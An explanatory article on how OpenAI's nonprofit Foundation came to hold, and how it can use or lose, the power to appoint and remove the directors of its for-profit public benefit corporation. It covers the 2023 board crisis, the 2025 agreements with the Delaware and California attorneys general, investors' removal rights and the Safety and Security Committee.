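# The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group PBC

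## How nonprofit control of OpenAI came into dispute, 2015 to September 2025

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, consists of a nonprofit founded in 2015, now named the OpenAI Foundation, and a for-profit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, that does the research and runs the business. The Foundation alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them. It holds this power under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who in October 2025 made it a condition of not objecting to OpenAI's reorganisation. Both parts share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ten months before the agreements, OpenAI had published a plan that left the nonprofit with no power to appoint or remove the corporation's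 directors.

### Directors, duties and attorneys general

A corporation's board of directors appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and supervises the executives who run the business. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. Much of the dispute over OpenAI is about whose interests its directors must serve.

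The directors of an ordinary company serve the corporation and its stockholders, so they aim at financial return. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors must serve its charitable purpose and may not hand its profits to private owners. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit. Under Delaware law, as OpenAI's lawyers summarised it in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a PBC's directors must balance that benefit, the interests of the people whom the company materially affects, and the interests of stockholders. This duty is weaker than a charity's duty to put its mission first, because a PBC's directors might well be allowed to give profit the greater weight in some decision, while a charity's directors would breach their duty if they sacrificed its purpose for profit.

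Stockholders can sue a company's directors for neglecting their duty. A charity has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous and scattered to go to court, so state law makes the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, responsible for holding its directors to their duty. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware, and California's, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI held its charitable assets in California. Either could try to block a restructuring, which gave them leverage that OpenAI's other critics lacked.

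### A charity with a business underneath

In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit laboratory that would work for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its first co-chairs. Donors pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving about $137 million in cash.

The founding documents accompany OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. Under the certificate of incorporation, OpenAI had no stock and did not exist for "the private gain of any person". The bylaws made the directors the corporation's members and gave them the exclusive right to elect directors and the power to remove any of them "with or without cause". Outsiders therefore had no vote, and whoever held a majority on the board could keep it.

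Donations did not cover the cost of computing power. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that building AGI would take around $10 billion, and it set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

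The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary by wholly owning its manager, OpenAI GP LLC. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and nonprofit groups, described this as full management control. The nonprofit's directors could make decisions for the business and dismiss its chief executive themselves, without having to choose a separate set of directors and wait for them to act. Because the attorneys general supervised the nonprofit's board, their authority also extended to the business.

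### November 2023

The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as directors. OpenAI (2023) said the board dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The remaining directors were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

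Within three days, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, unless the directors opposing Altman's return reinstated him and resigned, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023). Mira Murati, the technology chief who had brought complaints about Altman's management to the board, was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had told Altman of the dismissal, signed too, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Investors were pressing for the same result, and Microsoft signalled that it would not stand in the way, according to *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* (South China Morning Post). The board agreed to Altman's return four days after the dismissal.

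People still dispute why the staff sided with Altman. OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta there was no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity. A former employee who had signed the letter told the journalist Garrison Lovely, who writes the newsletter Obsolete, that a sale of employees' shares was under way at the time and that people "had millions of dollars on the line". The former employee also said many signed because they thought the alternative was the end of OpenAI.

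On either account, the board lost for practical reasons. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the staff stay, and without them it would have had little left to govern, because most of what it governed consisted of their work and of computers that Microsoft supplied. The episode shows that a power to dismiss depends on how employees, investors and suppliers respond. But one badly prepared dismissal does not show that every such attempt must fail, and a board that had explained its reasons in more detail might have held out longer.

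The episode also changed who held the power. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman later left, and OpenAI added five independent directors in the months after his return. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever". *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (Axios, 2025) judged that a repeat of November 2023 remained possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice, because Altman now had much more control over the board.

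### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors wanted a simpler structure. In the October 2024 funding round, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion, they made their investment conditional on a restructuring within two years. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after the plan became public. Her office worked with Bonta's and hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser.

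On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors needed conventional equity at this scale of funding, and that the existing structure did not allow the board to directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission.

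Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, immediately objected that the proposal left open how voting rights would be divided (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). Press reports put the nonprofit's future stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) later calculated as between 9 and 19 percent of the business. With ordinary shares, the nonprofit would have had only a minority stockholder's votes.

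### Musk's bid and the idea of special votes

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and ran a rival company, xAI, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board refused. Nolan (2025) explained in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that the board was free to do so because a charity's directors have no duty to take the best price. After a conversion, however, a buyer might gather votes from the PBC's other stockholders and outvote the nonprofit.

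Days later the Financial Times reported that Altman and the board were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit. Such rights can let a holder with a small share of the stock decide who sits on the board. They were meant to preserve the directors' power against an unsolicited bid, though OpenAI had made no firm decision, according to Reuters' *OpenAI weighs special voting rights to guard against hostile takeovers, FT reports* (2025). The nonprofit could also have used the votes to overrule investors such as Microsoft.

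From the start, the shares could therefore both keep the business tied to its mission and protect the people in charge from a hostile buyer. The Financial Times noted that companies often issue such shares to entrench their founders. The two uses are compatible, and someone who thinks Musk would have been a worse steward may welcome both. But the shares protect whoever is in charge equally well whether or not the nonprofit's board is serious about safety.

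### The campaign of spring 2025

On 9 April a group of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring. They wanted a proper valuation of OpenAI's charitable assets and their transfer to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

On 17 April, Not For Private Gain (2025) sent both attorneys general an open letter, mainly about control. Its signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and several former OpenAI employees. They argued that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose is to make AGI go well and money could not buy it comparable influence over how AGI develops. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They added that the nonprofit would only be exchanging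 its existing financial interest for shares, and would apparently receive nothing for giving up control.

OpenAI based its case on competition. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the unusual structure, and that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI and Meta up to $65 billion. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would come from companies with no charitable mission. The letter's signatories had anticipated this argument. They said that OpenAI's duty to put humanity first was the main difference between it and those companies, and that the plan would remove that duty. They also wanted to keep the profit caps. OpenAI had cited investors' unfamiliarity with the caps, but the signatories pointed out that it had not explained why simplifying its capital structure required ending nonprofit control.

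On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all and that the company would remove the profit caps. Altman and the board's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Delaware's Department of Justice later described the change as the result of "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

The large investors did not withdraw. ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash. Now What?* (2025) reports that Altman said SoftBank remained committed to its full $40 billion investment, which the Japanese investor could have halved if the restructuring failed. Lovely quoted SoftBank's finance chief as saying that from SoftBank's point of view "nothing has really changed". Either nonprofit control had never been the real obstacle to raising money, or the new kind of control was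 too weak to worry an investor.

### What "control" left open

The announcement of 5 May did not define control. OpenAI said the nonprofit would become a "large shareholder", which suggested a stake of less than a majority. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told ProMarket that the nonprofit would then need "outsize voting rights". Jennings said she would check whether the nonprofit kept "appropriate control". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen doubted that the label mattered much, because he thought the existing arrangement had already failed to uphold the mission.

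In a follow-up letter of 12 May, Not For Private Gain cited press reports that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could dismiss the PBC's directors. Without that power, a nonprofit that had chosen a director badly would have to wait for the director's term to end. The coalition argued that even with that power the nonprofit would lose much of its control, because a stockholder that elects directors does not manage the company. To dismiss the chief executive, as its board did in November 2023, the nonprofit would first have to replace enough of the PBC's directors, and the new board would then have to make the decision.

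The coalition also objected that replacing the PBC's directors might not change their decisions. If directors put profit before the mission because they believed their duty to balance interests required it, the nonprofit could dismiss them, but their successors would have the same duty and might feel bound to decide the same way on the same facts. The coalition therefore wanted the PBC's charter to put the mission first, a demand that the attorneys general later met only for safety and security issues. The objection has merit, but balancing interests leaves room for judgment, and directors who care more about the mission will probably decide differently. The value of the power to dismiss directors therefore depends heavily on whom the nonprofit appoints.

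Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers replied to the April petition that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". Any change of mission or sale of the PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent. The word "sole" applied to appointing directors but not to removing them, and this difference remained in the final terms. The reply became public only when Lovely obtained it. Tyler Whitmer, one of the coalition's lawyers, welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit still had over the subsidiary.

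The lawyers had also written that details "remain to be determined". Through the summer of 2025, Jennings's office continued to review the new plan, focusing on whether the safety mission would come first, whether the nonprofit would control the PBC, and whether the nonprofit would be treated fairly in money and access to technology. At the end of September, the power to dismiss directors was still only an intention stated in a lawyers' letter.

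## October 2025: the terms for appointing and removing directors

OpenAI signed an agreement with Bonta's office on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection, with largely the same conditions, the next day. That morning the company also filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware corporation and fixes the rights of its stock. The power over directors therefore comes from both the agreements, which the two states can enforce, and the certificate, which governs the company and its stockholders under corporate law.

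### Appointment

The company has several classes of stock. According to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, the certificate allows about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares. Most of this stock matters to its owners as a claim on the company's value, but the Foundation's Class N common stock carries the power to appoint and remove directors.

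Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation controls the company for as long as it holds Class N stock, and the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. The board fills each seat by a vote of its members. Microsoft, the employees and the other investors have no vote on these appointments, however many shares they own. They also have no vote on who sits on the Foundation's board, which still elects its own members.

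Two other paragraphs restrict whom the Foundation can appoint. Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning they do not work for the company and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. The company's board decides who meets this test. In October 2025 it had eight members, and only Altman was an employee. But Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* pointed out that three others, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its commercial success. If those three are also excluded, only four of the eight were independent, one short of a majority. Not For Private Gain (2026) later rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on this point, while accepting that the board passes if independence only means not working for OpenAI.

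Paragraph 14 concerns the overlap between the two boards. A director who sits on both and votes on removing the company's directors is voting on close colleagues, and possibly on himself or herself. At the start, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board; the exception was the chair of the Safety and Security Committee. Within a year, at least one more "current" Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, "current" means that someone already on both boards had to leave the company's. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own condition more loosely, as at least two nonprofit-only directors, which the Foundation could meet by adding a new director.

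### Removal

In both the California memorandum and the conditions that the Delaware Department of Justice listed, the word "sole" covers appointing directors but not removing them, as in the lawyers' letter of May 2025. This matters because, under the certificate, someone other than the Foundation can also remove directors.

Not For Private Gain set out the rule, which is in Article V, paragraph 3. Stockholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than one third of the board in any twelve months. With eight directors, those other stockholders can remove at most two in that period.

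The Foundation has no such limit and a much easier procedure. Its board can remove a company director by an ordinary board vote, while other stockholders would have to organise a vote among thousands of holders with different interests. The Foundation could replace all eight directors at once. It could not dismiss the chief executive directly, and the company's October 2025 bylaws make dismissal harder by requiring the votes of two thirds of the non-employee directors, according to trial documents reported in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). There are seven non-employee directors, so five would have to agree.

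OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Both statements are accurate, but neither mentions that investors can also remove directors. Several outside readers missed this. The law firm Cozen O'Connor, in *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, described an exclusive authority "to appoint and remove". Even Obsolete, which had obtained and published the certificate, wrote that the nonprofit would have sole authority over both appointment and removal.

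### How hard would it be for investors to remove a director?

Which shareholders can together reach the two-thirds vote needed to remove directors depends on who owns the voting shares. After the recapitalization, Microsoft held 27% of the company, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*. We assume that these percentages are also shares of the vote on removal, and that two thirds means two thirds of all votes, not only of those cast.

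If investors want to remove a director and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, the investors need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90% of the other votes. In general, if the Foundation holds a fraction *s* of the votes and opposes removal, the investors need (2/3) ÷ (1 − *s*) of the rest.

Employees and other investors could not reach the required vote without Microsoft. If Microsoft voted no or did not vote, only their 47 points would be left. Even with Microsoft's support, they would need 39.7 of those points, or about 84% of their shares.

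The Foundation's percentage will fall if the company issues new shares to others. If it fell to 20%, the investors would need 66.7 of the remaining 80 points, or about 83% of the other votes, down from 90%. New shares would also dilute Microsoft. If both stakes shrank in proportion, Microsoft would hold about 21%, and a removal would still fail without Microsoft's votes. The Foundation could block a removal by itself only if it held more than a third of the votes, which it does not.

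Whatever the percentages, only the Foundation can appoint the replacement. If investors removed two directors because they thought them too concerned with the mission and too little with returns, the Foundation could appoint two people with the same views. The investors would then have to wait until the twelve-month limit allowed them to try again.

Not For Private Gain still regards the investors' power to remove directors as a weakness, because investors can use it against exactly the directors who put the mission first. It argued that without the one-third limit, investors could in theory have cancelled out the power to appoint by removing every new director at once. The limit prevents this, but directors who want to keep their seats still have some reason not to anger the largest investors. That pressure is probably small while a removal needs nearly every other investor's vote, but it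 would grow if the Foundation's stake shrank a lot.

To investors, the same right looks too weak. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call the people who guard OpenAI's mission "fully insulated" because investors have no "kill switch" to take away their power. Investors in Anthropic, a rival AI company, do have one, because a large enough majority of its stockholders can dismiss the people who guard its mission. OpenAI's investors can remove some of the company's directors, but they cannot remove the Foundation's directors or end their power to appoint the company's directors.

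Fried and Reiter think this is dangerous for the mission as well as for investors. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the agreement with its Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted. Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 as a second failure of this kind.

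They acknowledge that two cases are not many. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also worked well enough for two decades, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. They also accept that guardians are less able to protect the public if a kill switch lets investors dismiss them. Anyone who wants the Foundation to be able to resist its investors will therefore see the lack of a kill switch as an advantage.

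### What protects the power

A right to appoint directors would be worth little if the company could rewrite its certificate or create rival voting stock. Under paragraph 7 of the California memorandum, the company therefore needs the Foundation's prior written approval to do any of six things while the Foundation holds Class N stock:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
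- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- issue or create other stock with a vote on electing directors, with an exception for Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the holder of Class N stock.

The exception in the fifth item lets the company issue Class B common stock in an acquisition or similar deal, and authorise more Class B stock, without asking the Foundation. This is puzzling because, if only the Foundation appoints directors, Class B stock should have no vote on electing them and so should not need an exception. The wording suggests that Class B stock can carry a vote, since it treats it as stock that would otherwise fall under a rule about voting stock. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft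 In Human History*, instead took the paragraph to mean that the company can issue Class B stock but cannot give it a vote. Class B holders may be meant to elect directors if the Foundation ever gives up its Class N stock, which would explain the exception. While the Foundation keeps that stock, only it can appoint directors, despite the exception.

The sixth item covers only changes that harm the Foundation as the holder of Class N stock, and harm it more than other holders. A change that hurt all stockholders equally, or that hurt the Foundation only as an owner of ordinary shares, would not need approval under the sixth item. The approval rights also do not guarantee the Foundation's percentage of the company, so they do not prevent the dilution in the example above.

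The attorneys general oversee the Foundation's use of these rights. Under paragraph 19, the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, or an amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce the rights of Class N stock. It must also give notice before either headquarters leaves California. According to Not For Private Gain, Delaware has a parallel notice condition that doesn't cover headquarters moves.

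To be valid, the Foundation's notice must include all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs. These terms matter because the attorney general has only 21 days to understand a large corporate transaction.

### What could end it

The approval rights protect the Foundation against the company, but they do not stop the Foundation's own board from giving up the power to appoint and remove directors. Paragraph 2 of the California memorandum leaves the decision to relinquish Class N stock, "if ever", to that board. Zvi Mowshowitz noticed this immediately and asked what would happen if Altman wanted the board to relinquish the stock.

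The Foundation keeps its sole power to appoint directors, its power to remove them and its six approval rights only as long as it holds Class N stock, so giving up the stock would end all of them. The memorandum would remain in force, because neither side can terminate it without the other's consent, but its promises about control would no longer apply.

The Foundation would probably have to give notice before surrendering its Class N stock. Paragraph 19 does not mention such a surrender, but it does list a change of control of the company, and a surrender would very likely count as one because the stock confers control. A lawyer for OpenAI could still dispute this, and a clause that explicitly covered surrender would have been safer.

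The memorandum gives the attorney general notice of the change but no power to veto it. The attorney general can, however, go to court before the change takes effect. A board that gave away control of the company for nothing, or for the benefit of its investors, would have trouble showing that it had served the mission. But the attorney general would have to bring the case quickly and persuade a judge that the directors had breached their duty, not merely made a debatable decision.

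The Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors is secure against investors and against the company's managers acting alone. It is much less secure if the Foundation's own directors want to end it, and then it depends on whether an elected official is willing to sue. That situation had not arisen by September 2026. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and that the company had not amended its certificate.

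### The 26% stake and the warrant

The Foundation also owns ordinary shares in the company. Taylor valued this 26% stake at about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. By September 2026 the shares were worth close to $200 billion.

The Foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on this stake. It could sell all its ordinary shares and still choose every director, as long as it kept its Class N stock. Buying more than half of the ordinary shares would not let an investor choose any. The stake gives the Foundation money for its charitable work. It affects control mainly through the vote to remove directors, because each share the Foundation holds makes it harder for investors to reach two thirds.

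The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later on stated conditions. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the company's share price rises more than tenfold "after 15 years". Not For Private Gain understood this to mean a tenfold rise at any time within 15 years. The wording could also mean that only the price at the end of that period counts, which would be much less generous.

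Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant provides. The warrant depends on a tenfold rise in the share price. From the $500 billion starting point, that would make the company worth $5 trillion, or more if it has issued new shares in the meantime. Obsolete cited a report in The Information that at $5 trillion the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

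A separate dispute is whether the stake and the warrant fairly compensate the nonprofit for what it gave up. Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit, which lost its claim to profits above the old caps, ended up more than $250 billion worse off, and possibly more than $500 billion. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely one thinks it is that OpenAI will earn more than almost any company in history, since the caps mattered only in that case. Mowshowitz was much happier with the terms on control, and thought they would matter more than the money if the Foundation kept them and used them wisely.

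However, the Foundation's financial interest could affect how it uses its control. Not For Private Gain warned that the share warrant rewards the Foundation for fast growth, including when caution would serve the public better. The Foundation stands to receive those shares, and its board oversees the committee that can stop a model's release.

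## October and November 2025: how the terms were meant to protect safety, and the first objections

Both attorneys general presented the terms as a way to keep safety ahead of profit. The Delaware Department of Justice said Jennings's first aim was to stop the company's financial interests from diluting OpenAI's "public safety mission". Bonta said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, that OpenAI would prioritise safety, and that it would stay in California. Having secured those concessions, he told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

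### From the Foundation's board to the release of a model

To protect safety, the terms place duties on both boards and give the Foundation power over the company. The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and the public, so they should choose company directors who will serve the mission and replace those who do not. The company's directors may weigh profit against the mission in most decisions, but on safety and security issues they may consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards for a particular model or stop its release. If the Foundation's directors neglect their duties, the attorneys general can take them to court.

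The mission-only rule, in paragraph 8 of the agreement with the California Attorney General, granted part of what Not For Private Gain had asked for in May 2025. Suppose a new model might help people make biological weapons, and three more months of testing would cost the company $5 billion in sales. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the lost sales against the danger, but the rule bars OpenAI's directors from considering the stockholders' loss.

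The directors could still consider how lost sales would affect the mission. Lost sales might mean less money for safety research, and OpenAI's lawyers had already argued to Bonta that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would come from companies with no charitable mission. A director who sincerely believes this can vote for an early release without breaking the rule, because the argument is about the mission. Outsiders would struggle to tell that director from one who simply wanted the sales. This is a good reason to require the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important decision, as Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to do in November 2025.

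In autumn 2025 the committee had four members, all directors of the Foundation. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The others were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Under the California memorandum, the committee can halt a release even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Kolter cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

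### Why the Foundation needs both powers

Replacing directors is a slow way to change the company, but it can affect the whole business, including strategy, spending and the choice of chief executive. The committee can intervene in a single release without replacing anyone, but only on safety and security grounds. Lobbying, for example, is probably outside its remit, and Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying either.

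Nobody outside OpenAI and the attorneys general's offices knows exactly what "safety and security" covers. The California memorandum does not define the term, except to include everything the committee does in its official role. Tyler Whitmer, the coalition lawyer, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview recorded on 4 November 2025, that he thought the committee could at least argue that it decides its own remit. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that it could then constrain releases almost without limit.

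A narrower reading is also possible. The memorandum mentions "model development and deployment", which suggests that the committee can examine how the company trains a model, but it expressly mentions halting only "the release of models or AI systems". The committee's detailed powers are in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and in the contract with the company, and OpenAI had published neither by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain. Whether the committee could stop a dangerous training run may depend on those documents.

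The two powers also support each other. If the company's board ignored the committee, the Foundation could replace that board. But the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so it will probably be only as independent as that board allows. The Foundation must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require notice of changes to its membership. A board that wanted a more compliant committee could therefore try to replace its members.

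### What the attorneys general can enforce

An attorney general could sue either because OpenAI broke the agreement or because the Foundation's directors breached their duty to the mission. Disputes about the California memorandum's terms go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum is between the attorney general and the Foundation. The company, which came into existence the next day, did not sign it, so California would most naturally sue the Foundation for failing to make the company comply. Bonta agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate information, and he reserved all his other rights.

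The terms also give the attorneys general regular information about OpenAI. In California, members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available four times a year. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that these meetings were a minimum and that OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

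Not For Private Gain explained that an attorney general could, in principle, intervene if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. The second case would be hard to prove, because the attorney general would have to learn of the danger, probably from OpenAI itself, and then show that this was the committee's motive. A lawsuit might also come too late to prevent the release. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more, because directors do not want to explain a careless decision to a judge.

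Under Delaware law, holders of at least 2% of a PBC's shares can also sue on the company's behalf if its directors neglect its public benefit. Whitmer knew of no reported suit of this kind, but he thought the mission-only rule made one more likely to succeed because the directors could not defend themselves by pointing to the other stockholders' profits.

### Directors who oversee themselves

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the coalition, thought the near-total overlap between the two boards significantly undermined the power to appoint and remove directors, according to Obsolete. Not For Private Gain added that if the shared directors were loyal mostly to the company, the power would mainly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

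OpenAI said it wanted shared directors "to avoid fragmented governance". Whitmer accepted that such overlap is common in corporate groups and thought it could have an advantage, because directors who took their duty to humanity seriously could act on it in the company without persuading a separate board. He would still have preferred the boards to share only about two directors.

The agreements still allow people to serve as directors of both organisations but try to make this safer. Shared directors owe separate duties to each organisation and must attend annual training on them. The company's chief compliance officer gives the training with outside lawyers, so a company employee helps teach the directors how to oversee the company. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, pointed out to critics that the Foundation's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys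 general can enforce.

On safety, a shared director's two duties should rarely conflict, because the mission-only rule requires the company's directors to put the mission first too. On other matters they do conflict, because a shared director may reasonably favour profit in a company decision and must then judge, for the Foundation, whether that decision served the mission well enough. Training can remind directors of their duties but cannot make them impartial about their own work. Even on the committee, three of the four members were shared directors, so the outside chair was in the minority.

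### Is unused control real?

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen thought the arrangement should not be allowed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’* limits his claim to the period since November 2023, which is more accurate because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman that month. As evidence that the business was in charge, he cited the hurried release of the video generator Sora 2 and the announcement that ChatGPT would produce erotica.

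Weissman expected the Foundation to side with management and not use its power, which would leave management safe from stockholders as well. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its resources, including the value of its control, to new charities.

This is a strong objection, because a power that nobody expects the board to use will not influence executives much. But outsiders cannot easily observe successful oversight. If a committee asks for more tests and the company agrees, the public may see only a later release date. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays. The agreements also gave the attorneys general specific promises to check and regular meetings at which to ask about them, which Weissman's argument did not allow for. Dissolving the nonprofit would have given its money to more independent people, but it would also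 have raised the difficult question of who should control the company afterwards.

### Investors, money and staff

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the stockholders' power to remove mission-minded directors "shouldn't be a headline". He guessed that Microsoft had negotiated for it.

The mission-only rule partly addresses the worry that the warrant rewards speed. The committee may not consider the financial interests of stockholders, including the Foundation. But committee members could reason that more money for the Foundation means more money for the mission, and it is unclear whether the rule forbids that reasoning.

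The committee's lack of staff may be a bigger practical problem. Its members are part-time directors, while the company has thousands of employees working on fast-changing technology. Whitmer thought leaving the work to four directors alone would be "a big failure mode", and Wiblin said dozens of technical staff would not be excessive. Directors without experts of their own must largely rely on the company to tell them which risks deserve attention.

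Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum gives the Foundation a way to fix this. The company must provide, without charge, the staff, technology and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for researchers and computing power to run its own tests. But borrowed researchers would still depend on the company for their careers, so the committee would probably also need some staff whom the Foundation employs. Whitmer wondered whether the members would have the courage to block a product worth billions of dollars. Good staff would at least give them stronger grounds for doing so.

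### A loss or a gain?

In November 2025, the coalition Not For Private Gain called the result "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but "a substantial improvement" on the plan of December 2024. The table gives a shortened version of the coalition's comparison.

| | Before October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
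| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | A minority stockholder's votes | Power over directors; approval on safety and security |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's powers and the agreements |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop and assist | Yes | Not by default | Yes, but not in the company's certificate |

The last row refers to a promise in the OpenAI Charter that if a careful project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general made the company adopt the Charter as its principles, but the coalition noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the certificate.

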